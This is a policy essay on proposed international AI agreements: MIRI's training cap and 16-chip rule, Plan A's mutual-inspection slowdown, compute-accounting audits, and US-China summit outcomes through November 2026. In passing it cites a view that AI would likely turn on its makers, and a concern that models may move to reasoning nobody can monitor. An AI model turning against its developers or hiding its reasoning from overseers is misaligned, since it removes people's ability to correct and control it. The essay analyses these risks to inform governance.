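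If inspectors could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This could be expensive at first. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, so a treaty signed soon might interrupt a lot of ordinary inference. Scher and colleagues suggest slowing the connections between chips, which would hinder training more than inference because training currently needs much more bandwidth.

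The United States and China would govern through an Executive Council, which could admit other members later. Each would have a veto, which weakens the inspections. A short-notice visit to a suspicious site would need the Council's unanimous approval, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. Both would therefore also rely on their intelligence agencies, and the technical body would pass them everything it learned.

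### Why sixteen chips lead to limits on research

At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP a day. They would therefore need:

- 10^22 ÷ (5.5 × 10^20), or about 18 days, to reach the size at which monitoring begins;
- 10^24 ÷ (5.5 × 10^20), or about 1,800 days, to reach the ban.

Someone with a small undeclared cluster would therefore need five years to break the ban. Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and run at 50% of their rated speed.

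Better algorithms would shorten the wait. The table shows how long 16 chips would take to produce a model as capable as one that needs 10^24 FLOP today, if the compute required falls by two-thirds each year.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | Days at 40% of rated speed | Days on the draft's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 1,810 | 730 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 600 | 240 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 200 | 81 |
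| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 | 27 |

After three years, the five-year wait has shrunk to about 67 days. After a little more than four years, the same capability needs less than 10^22 FLOP, so anyone could train the model legally without telling the technical body. The technical body could lower its limits, but it would then have to find ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

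Progress may also be faster than the table assumes. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* reports that recent gains look much larger than threefold a year. A single discovery can bring a sudden jump. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, almost two years of progress at the usual rate.

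The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. The restrictions cover work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, better AI chips and new ways to make them. They also cover methods for training one model across scattered sites. A hundred hidden clusters of 16 chips each would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if they could work together without losing efficiency. The technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which only to monitor. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

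### Finding the chips and watching the researchers

Scher and colleagues expect authorities to start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days. Finding the rest would take until the second year. But Article V of their treaty gives states only 120 days to locate and move every cluster of more than 16 chips, so many signatories would probably start out in breach. MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips.

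A registry limited to new chips would be much easier and would soon cover most of the world's AI compute. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of chips that remain hidden, not their share of the total. They are right when the cap is this low, because if even 1% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford HAI's count stayed hidden and could be linked, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four hours.

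Research is harder to monitor than chips. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, and suggests that governments could monitor many of them. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on closely related ones. They would also track where these people worked and place auditors in some organisations. *Article IX*, part of an earlier draft, assigned the auditing to a central agency. It also raised the idea of treating the deliberate development of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

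This is a lot of surveillance for people who may have broken no law, and a foreign government would do some of it, although their own could supervise the interviews. The precedents are not very reassuring. Under a US law of 1946, some nuclear information is secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled the question. A gentler model is the centre that Western governments and Russia set up in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. It gave people a reason to comply, and an AI treaty would need something similar for engineers it put out of work.

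A new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues concede, so the surveillance might still miss it.

The restrictions could also slow safety research, some of which requires studying more capable models. Scher and colleagues think it would be reckless to count on AI soon doing much of the alignment work, because early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem and better ones may not be safe to trust. Supporters of Plan A, a 2026 proposal for a slowdown, are more hopeful about using AI for this work under tight control.

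Existing models are another weak point. The draft mainly restricts training, on the grounds that in August 2025 it was not obvious that existing models could do much to help build superintelligence. If models can automate AI research, a treaty would have to control what people use them for, which is far more intrusive. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after publication. Every model trained before then would stay in use, so a treaty that controls only training becomes less adequate the longer it is delayed.

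### A halt only if tests show too much risk

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, had proposed a milder treaty in March of that year. They reviewed earlier proposals, whose lowest thresholds for regulation ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and left the number to the national AI safety institutes. In their "conditional" treaty, a run above the threshold would trigger audits:

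1. The institutes, or other public bodies, would test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings.
2. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and how it manages risk.
3. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to make sure that work on the model paused.

The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones, and it would need both the United States and China to join. Unlike MAGIC, it would not exempt an international laboratory.

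This would preserve far more civilian benefit than a fixed cap, since a large model that passed the tests could go ahead. But it relies heavily on those tests. Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote the British institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a low score on such tests is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can may still be of little help.

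Many models would therefore fall into a grey area, and the proposal is unclear about what should happen to them. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that the risk is acceptable, but they require a pause only when the institutes determine that it is not. The treaty could become almost as strict as a cap if doubt were enough to stop a project, but otherwise it might stop very few projects.

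Trust is also a problem, because an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. Washington would then have to accept a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese military model. Under a cap, inspectors need to establish only how much computing took place, which is still hard but leaves less room for argument.

MIRI's earlier draft of the agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, advises against smaller first steps that leave AI research running, because the situation may not become clearer in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by two MIRI researchers, considers several possible futures and concludes that every path except one that builds the ability to halt AI carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The November draft is more open to gradual steps and includes a possible route that starts with joint declarations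 and chip tracking, then adds advance notice of large training runs. The audits in the conditional treaty would fit well into those early stages.

### Enforcement without consent

Members would first respond to a government that broke the rules, or one that never signed, with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, or by appealing to the UN Security Council. If that failed, or in an emergency, any member could take "protective actions", which include hacking a project, seizing its chips and bombing its data centre. The attacker would have to explain its actions publicly, limit harm to civilians where practical and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

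The draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a run of 10^24 FLOP, costing only around $1 million, could provide grounds for such action. Force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the Executive Council would review it afterwards. But the Council works by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

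Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, although lawyers disagree about how far that right covers striking first. They also point to the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which show that powerful states will bomb a weaker one to stop it from developing a technology. The strikes are a poor guide to what anyone could do if China or the United States broke the agreement, because an attack on either could lead to nuclear war.

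Other states would have hardly any say. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would bind everyone once the Council agreed to it. A country that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. A member could leave on a year's notice, but only after giving up its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even Taiwan, where TSMC is based, might not be a party. The draft suggests that it declare itself bound, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

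MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) defends the arrangement by comparing it to a defensive military alliance that former enemies form against an urgent common threat. The comparison suits the United States and China if both are frightened enough. It works less well for a country that does not share their fear, because that country could become the alliance's target. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join once they understand the danger, and would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure. Some of these states would join mainly because staying out was worse, which is a poor basis for legitimacy. Giving other members a vote on amendments and the use of force would help, but the United States and China might then refuse to sign.

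### The costs and how low to set the cap

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would have drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. Overall, Scher and colleagues argue that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous.

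On authoritarian abuse, they argue that if a company built an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off, the treaty's own powers are the more immediate danger. The draft's rules against leaks include supervising inspectors whenever they read code and data, and using less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. Chinese inspectors would still see the code behind new American models, though these secrets would be worth less if developers could use only listed methods.

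The level of the cap is the easiest part to criticize. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI does not consider the frontier models of that time dangerous in the relevant sense. It replies that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and that a driver who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead in the fog should brake. Scher and colleagues add that earlier arms treaties have also set limits below existing levels, such as the 1922 naval treaty, which made the great powers scrap dozens of warships.

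A cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow the limit on unmonitored clusters to rise to 160 chips with the same five-year wait, and inspectors would have a better chance of finding clusters of that size. But it would reduce the safety margin by about two years at the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how effective the limits on research are. If they fail, even the lower cap would not be adequate for long.

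### What stands without the extinction estimate

Several parts of the draft make sense even to someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely. A register of large clusters, tracking of new chips, advance notice of big training runs and protection for whistleblowers would be just as useful for licensing or for a chip agreement. For those purposes, the register could start at clusters of 1,000 chips, which authorities are more likely to find than smaller ones. The conditional treaty also makes sense to such a reader, because the decision would depend on test results instead of a forecast.

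A cap is harder to defend on other grounds. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also reduce the risks of war, misuse and mass unemployment. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, they cite a late-2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is public support for it and scientific consensus that it is safe. But governments could give society time to adjust by capping training near the present frontier, without going far below it.

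The 16-chip rule, the surveillance of researchers and the right to bomb data centres depend on the argument that AI could cause human extinction. No government could reasonably justify them as a way to protect jobs. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone amounts to eight million expected deaths, so the estimated risk does not have to be as high as 10%. But the treaty would also have to remove more danger than it created, and a standing permission to attack data centres could start a war.

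## A slowdown under mutual inspection (2026)

Scher and colleagues would halt frontier training until developers could continue safely. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed continuing slowly instead. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a deal in which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres and keep building new ones, but hold back AI research so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Both had worked on *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that Vice President JD Vance read.

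The plan is written as a year-by-year story. In it, foreign governments act in their own interests, but the American government makes only good decisions, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains. (The blog's author wrote small parts of the plan.) The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he considers every alternative worse.

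### The terms of the deal

Kokotajlo set out four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published:

- Buy time. Governments would forbid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, faster and faster.
- Open up research. Companies would publish almost everything about how they train models, though their customers' conversations would remain private.
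- Spread capability. Other firms and countries would catch up with the leaders, so that no company or government had a monopoly.
- Make progress reversible. If the deal failed, each side would lose the data centres it had built since signing, so that nobody could race ahead with far more compute than before.

Under the plan in hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, both countries would start by declaring their compute and pausing new training runs. In the scenario, this pause lasts about six months in 2029. Companies then resume training under a ceiling on capabilities, which the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause again when AI matches the best human experts, and spend several years using it to work on alignment. If alignment remains unsolved, the second pause can continue indefinitely.

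Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would each regulate their own companies and check each other's results, without a global regulator. The certification regime of 2023 also left regulation to national governments, but it kept foreign inspectors away from companies to protect their secrets. Plan A can let the two countries station auditors in each other's data centres because it gives up most of those secrets anyway.

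According to Astral Codex Ten, other countries would join as observers with little real say. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the income. These terms are more generous than those of the 2024 chip agreement, but hardly more democratic.

Astral Codex Ten gives three main reasons for aiming for 2040 rather than a later date. First, arms agreements tend to collapse within a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years. Second, a hidden project would eventually make dangerous progress. Third, better chips and algorithms would one day let a university-sized cluster train a dangerous model, and no inspectorate could keep up after that.

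### What the inspectors would see

*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to *AI 2040*, describes the inspections and divides data centres into two kinds. Inference centres would only run approved models for customers. Anyone could send them a request, but only verified answers from those models could leave. Research centres would do the training and experiments. Tech companies would still own them, but both governments' auditors and monitoring devices would make sure that each company logged what it did there.

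The logs would go into two databases. One would hold model weights and some of the training data, and no human could read it directly. The other would hold code, prompts and the AI's written reasoning. Members of the public could ask for anything in the second database, and whatever left the building would go into a public record. They could also buy computing time in a research centre and run experiments on the newest models, with the same access as the company's own researchers.

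A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft of the weights. With this limit alone, a thief who had the whole connection could still take a one-terabyte model in under 12 days. Astral Codex Ten expects such a theft to take decades, which would require either far larger models or a far slower connection. The public record of outgoing data would help, but only if someone noticed weights disguised as other data.

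Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion in total and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre. For a site with $1 billion of chips, that means at least $1–10 million. The price looks small for what governments would learn, but the devices are not ready. Astral Codex Ten expects them to take one or two years, whereas Harack and colleagues thought it would take five years of serious work before rules on computing in data centres could be verified. The devices would have less to do in the initial pause, when they would only have to show that a site was running finished models and not training new ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* concedes that if the pause came before the devices were ready, each country might have to shut down most of its GPUs for a while.

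### Could a hidden project catch up?

Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that a country could declare. Inspectors would trace the remaining chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Astral Codex Ten says that this would locate all but 1.5% of existing chips.

The project's own model estimates how much compute China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States carried out its side competently. The model's 80% confidence range for the amount China could hide undetected is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029. The world then has about 200 million and uses half of them for research, so the open projects would have about 200 times as much research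 compute as the hidden one.

That ratio is the basis for the claim that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The project would still be sizable in absolute terms, since 500,000 linked H100s could repeat Grok 4's training in about a month. Having so much less compute than everyone else holds the project back, but only if it cannot make up the difference with better algorithms.

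But open research would give it many of those algorithms. *AI 2040 transparency plan* very roughly guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak. The guess falls to 47% if research takes place inside a guarded site and outsiders see only edited reports, but researchers can still come and go. If neither researchers nor auditors can leave, it falls to 14%. The authors accept a 67% leak because they fear bad regulation more than hidden projects and think outside experts would catch mistakes that a few officials would miss.

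The plan's main defence is to have fewer new algorithms to leak. Companies would improve their models mostly by using more chips, which a hidden project cannot copy. This reliance on chips is why data centre construction would continue during a slowdown, but it also creates the plan's most serious weakness.

### What happens to the new chips if the deal fails

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the new data centres to flammable buildings put up beside a fire. The plan's figures imply that compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times faster.

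| Year in which the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Duration, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

Banned algorithms would add to the danger. Companies would publish methods before the governments ruled them too risky to use, and anyone cheating could start using all of them at once.

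The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". In Forethought's account, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either side cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres. Each country would also keep roughly its pre-deal stock of chips in storage, out of the other's reach.

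This might work if the victim noticed the cheating within hours and acted immediately. Forethought doubts both, but worries most about whether a government would go through with it. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own in return. To stop the cheat from rebuilding quickly, it would also have to hit chip factories and robots, which might make up most of the physical economy by the 2030s. The fear of retaliation that prevents attacks under nuclear deterrence would here discourage the punishment on which the deal depends.

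China would have a further reason to hesitate before punishing an American violation. In 2040 it would have 20% of the world's working AI compute and the United States 35%. Of the chips in storage, China would have 8% and the United States 80%. Punishing the violation would reduce China's capacity from more than half of America's to a tenth. A critic in the discussion below *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* imagines the opposite case, in which China destroys everyone's chips because its economy depends on them less. Both cases are plausible, and in both a government would decide based on who gains, which may have little to do with safety.

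Forethought suggests eventually letting very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but it would also give AI control of weapons under a plan that exists because people do not yet know how to trust AI.

### Limiting chips more than research

The alternative is to stop building data centres and chip factories, and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. Since there would be no huge stock of new chips, a breakdown of the agreement would be less dangerous. Forethought leans towards starting this way because governments could easily allow more chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones. A supporter of a similar variant, "Plan A*", commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, guesses that heavy limits on the supply of compute could often gain 15 to 30 years without much control of research.

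This design has two main drawbacks. First, with fewer chips, developers would have more reason to move from very large models that reason in readable words, which people can monitor, to efficient designs whose reasoning nobody can read. Second, hidden projects would also benefit from better software. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after three years 500,000 hidden chips could do what 13.5 million do now.

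The better choice depends largely on how many chips stay hidden. If inspectors could find almost all of them, limiting chips would be safer, because leaked algorithms would be of little use. If they could not, Plan A's reliance on visible hardware would make more sense. Nobody knows yet whether they could, which favours Forethought's order, at least until governments have tested how well they can find chips.

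### Who decides what is unsafe?

In an example from the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators consider the method safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president telephones Xi Jinping, they argue and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, a method becomes illegal everywhere when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

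*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a procedure. Agreements such as those of the World Trade Organization exist partly to settle disputes by means other than raw power, and two countries that could wreck each other's economies would want to know in advance how they would settle disagreements. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and deliberately chosen little, that it welcomed better ideas, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than none.

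The reply does not answer the objection that governments might refuse to sign without a procedure. A simple default rule would help. If a new method stayed banned until both countries approved it, a dispute like the one in 2031 would cause delay but not danger. If it stayed legal until both agreed to ban it, the less cautious regulator would determine when the ban began. The first rule fits the plan's aims better, although either country could use it to block a method in which its rival was ahead.

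Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* considers Plan A the best published blueprint but calls human conduct its weakest link. According to a post in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, the people in charge can still explain away the evidence when it appears. Monitoring devices can show that a company trained a model, but not whether a minister was honest about the risks. Open research would partly help, because outsiders could read the same evidence and object. The authors admit that it might also discourage companies from running tests that could embarrass them.

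### Would Washington and Beijing sign?

The authors expect China to want a deal because it is behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions this. It puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and lists the industries in which China leads, from batteries to industrial robots. It suggests that a confident rising power may not believe it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history. The author who replied accepted that this would weaken China's motive but added that it would strengthen America's, since a country that is falling behind has more reason to sign.

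Friedman's deeper objection, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that China would gain access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The AI Futures Project itself expects opposition from the leading companies and much of the US executive branch.

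Kokotajlo answers that Americans have reasons to sign. He thinks that under current conditions AI would more likely than not turn on its makers, and that a president or company in control of superintelligence could end American democracy. If American leaders came to share these fears, giving up the lead would seem a much smaller sacrifice. He compares the deal to the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which officials who distrusted each other planned together every day. But that alliance was fighting a common enemy, and it broke down soon after defeating it. Plan A would have to last at least a decade against a danger that many officials doubt.

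### Civilian use and privacy under Plan A

Plan A would preserve a great deal of civilian AI. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and governments then ration compute to limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a "citizens' dividend" supports everyone else. These figures are highly speculative. It is more certain that a slowdown in research need not take existing services away from anyone and leaves plenty of chips to run them.

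Privacy would suffer more. The plan allows "zero data retention", a promise not to store what users write, for ordinary tasks on models behind the frontier. It requires logs for riskier work, such as designing robots or studying dangerous pathogens. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that the plan would cap guaranteed zero retention at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, fewer than the 145,000 in the Grok 4 training example. A weaker, probabilistic promise could cover 100 million H100-equivalents, and inference with no retention promise could use up to 100 billion. If people do most of their work through AI, these rules would let governments watch nearly everything. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid this monitoring by running one at home.

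The author replied that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban and with much more private inference. This is a significant concession, and a government negotiating such a deal should accept it. Another reader observed that both governments could gain by adopting the inspections and dropping the privacy rules. Plan A includes penalties for secret training but no comparable penalty for a country that spies on its users.

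### Starting with companies at home

In August 2026, after employees of the leading AI companies had asked Washington to help slow automated AI development, the AI Futures Project suggested slowing American companies first. This would slow China too, since Chinese developers learn from American models. The project estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Domestic rules could therefore gain about a year, or longer if China adopted similar rules. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the US government's AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement.

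One option in *How to pace the US frontier* is to regulate how companies divide their compute. They might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish the safety research, because regulators could not reliably tell it from capabilities research. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then bear the whole cost but share the results with its competitors.

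Another option would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, so customers would get each new model before the company's own research agents did. This rule would have the most effect when progress was fastest, whereas a fixed share of compute would gain most of its extra time early on, when the models were less dangerous. But the fixed share has the political advantage of applying equally to every company, so a government could not easily use it to punish one it disliked.

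### Accounts of computing time

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how to check such a division. Their method, published on 17 November, has four steps:

1. A company logs every job with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the time and the user. For research it adds the code and data. For inference it records the model and whether the output goes into training.
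2. The company converts its chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose, using both AI and human reviewers. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as something else.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

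In the paper's example, a company without limits spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. Another 2% serves customers whose exchanges then go into training, which brings the total to 66%. Other customers get 19%, misuse monitoring gets 4%, other research gets 4%, and 7% is idle. Under a limit, capabilities research would get 20% and customers 51%. Customers would have more than twice as much computing power, but they would wait longer for better models.

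Auditors would catch large frauds through the random descriptions if they could recognise a mislabelled project. Projects with more compute are more likely to be chosen, so if 5% of the compute reported as harmless went to capabilities research, 30 descriptions would include a mislabelled project 79% of the time. Two consecutive reports would include at least one 95% of the time. Companies could also buy training data from a firm that had generated it on its own chips. Dean and Larsen think that either abuse could happen without anyone deliberately lying, so they want companies to deny both explicitly in reports that carry legal liability.

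They consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown that companies had strong reasons to evade. They think stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6%. If that means 6% of all a company's compute, a company reporting 20% might really be using 26%. OpenAI had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 6% would be the equivalent of 102,000 H100s. In 100 days, those chips could perform 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the American reporting thresholds. An error of this size might be tolerable in a slowdown, but it would make a ban ineffective.

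### Why a cap on use differs from a cap on training size

A cap on training size applies to each model, however much compute its developer has, while a cap on use covers everything a company does to improve its models, including small experiments, synthetic data and AI agents that help with research. Hundreds of small research jobs can each stay below a size limit but together exceed the share of compute a company may use for research. The difference between the caps matters more as developers use more compute to run models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this change could derail rules based on training compute.

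A cap on the share of compute used for research does not limit the size of the largest model. With 20% of its compute, OpenAI could have put 340,000 H100-equivalents into a single run and repeated Grok 4's training in about six weeks. A fixed share also becomes less strict as total compute grows. If a company's total compute grew 2.5 times a year, after about 16 months 20% of it would be as much compute as the original 66%. At that growth rate, regulators would have to cut the share by 60% every year to hold research compute constant. A company could also increase the compute it may use for research by buying more chips for customers, and if it abandoned the limit, it could switch those chips to research almost at once.

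The two caps also require different evidence. Inspectors can put an upper bound on the size of a training run by counting chips and days. They can enforce a cap on use only if they know what each job is for, and an experiment that makes a model safer may also make it more capable. The cap on use is much gentler on civilians, because it lets companies run their best models for customers and pushes them to do so. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, civilians would keep existing models, with only small updates.

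## What governments and companies have agreed to (2023–2026)

In three years of summits, the United States and China have promised to discuss AI risks and to set up a way of warning each other about serious incidents. According to Washington, they have also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. These commitments are much weaker than Plan A, which would require the two countries to open their data centres to each other's auditors.

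### Summits and UN bodies

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to study the risks together and to meet again, but the declaration placed no duty on anyone who trains a model. A smaller group, which did not include China, also backed government tests of new models before release.

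Six months later in Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.AI), made more specific promises. Each company would publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below that level. No other summit promise comes as close to a limit on training. But each company chooses its own level, judges its own models, and faces no penalty if it changes its mind.

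At the Paris summit of February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance told the delegates that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

That August, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Every member state can take part in the dialogue, including those with hardly any chips. But the panel must be "non-prescriptive" and cannot cover military AI. In February 2026, 117 states voted to appoint the panel's members, and the United States voted against. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the UN that his government rejected attempts at "centralized control and global governance of AI". If that remains American policy, it rules out every design that puts an international body above national regulators.

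In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and complained about the short supply of chips. His proposal focused on cooperation and help for developing countries, and did not include inspectors. In September 2026 Xi Jinping added an open-source AI network for developing economies. Such a network could spread useful AI quickly, but it would be hard to combine with Plan A, which bans new advanced open-weight models.

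### Companies ask for a slowdown

By mid-2026, some of the pressure for limits was coming from inside the industry. In June, Anthropic called for a verifiable way to slow frontier development. On 28 July, in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help slow automated AI development. The letter is not binding, but it suggests that some staff would be willing to speak to inspectors, which several of the verification methods described earlier require.

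In September two companies slowed down on their own, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". Sam Altman also cut back OpenAI's development work, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Both companies could reverse these decisions at any time. Amodei's warning explains why Anthropic wants verification, since a company that cannot see what its competitors are doing has good reason to speed up again.

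President Trump played down the need to slow AI development that month, telling reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins." On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. OpenAI had just asked governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing warnings about threats. The agreement Trump and Xi reached in Washington that week was much closer to OpenAI's request than to a slowdown.

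### The Washington summit

On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The American and Chinese leaders finished their talks without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

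The White House published its terms late the following night. The two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, and set up a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the dialogue is not specifically about AI that surpasses humans. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government's own statement calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both statements. Washington promised the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing promised it "in" November.

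China's commerce ministry said that officials had already held a first AI dialogue during trade talks a few days earlier, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first within the trade talks. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI before, in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president, but no regular meetings followed.

The incident channel might be meant for events like a recent near miss. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was taking nuclear components to Iran. American forces began an operation to board it, but a senior analyst stopped them at the last moment. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the trade talks, but neither government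 has linked the incident to the channel.

A quick call could help in a case like that. The mistake would not depend on how much compute went into the chatbot, and the controls on training would not have prevented it.

The governments have not said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. Huxiu reported that the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and that China wanted equal treatment so that Washington could not set the definition alone. For example, the published terms do not specify whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's test.

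### Did the dialogue meet in November?

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the US and China to share methods of testing AI models and create a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the two countries' AI talks had not yet taken place, and neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

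Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Their meeting lasted about an hour and covered AI, trade, farm exports and Iran. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue, since neither Beijing's account of the meeting nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions one.

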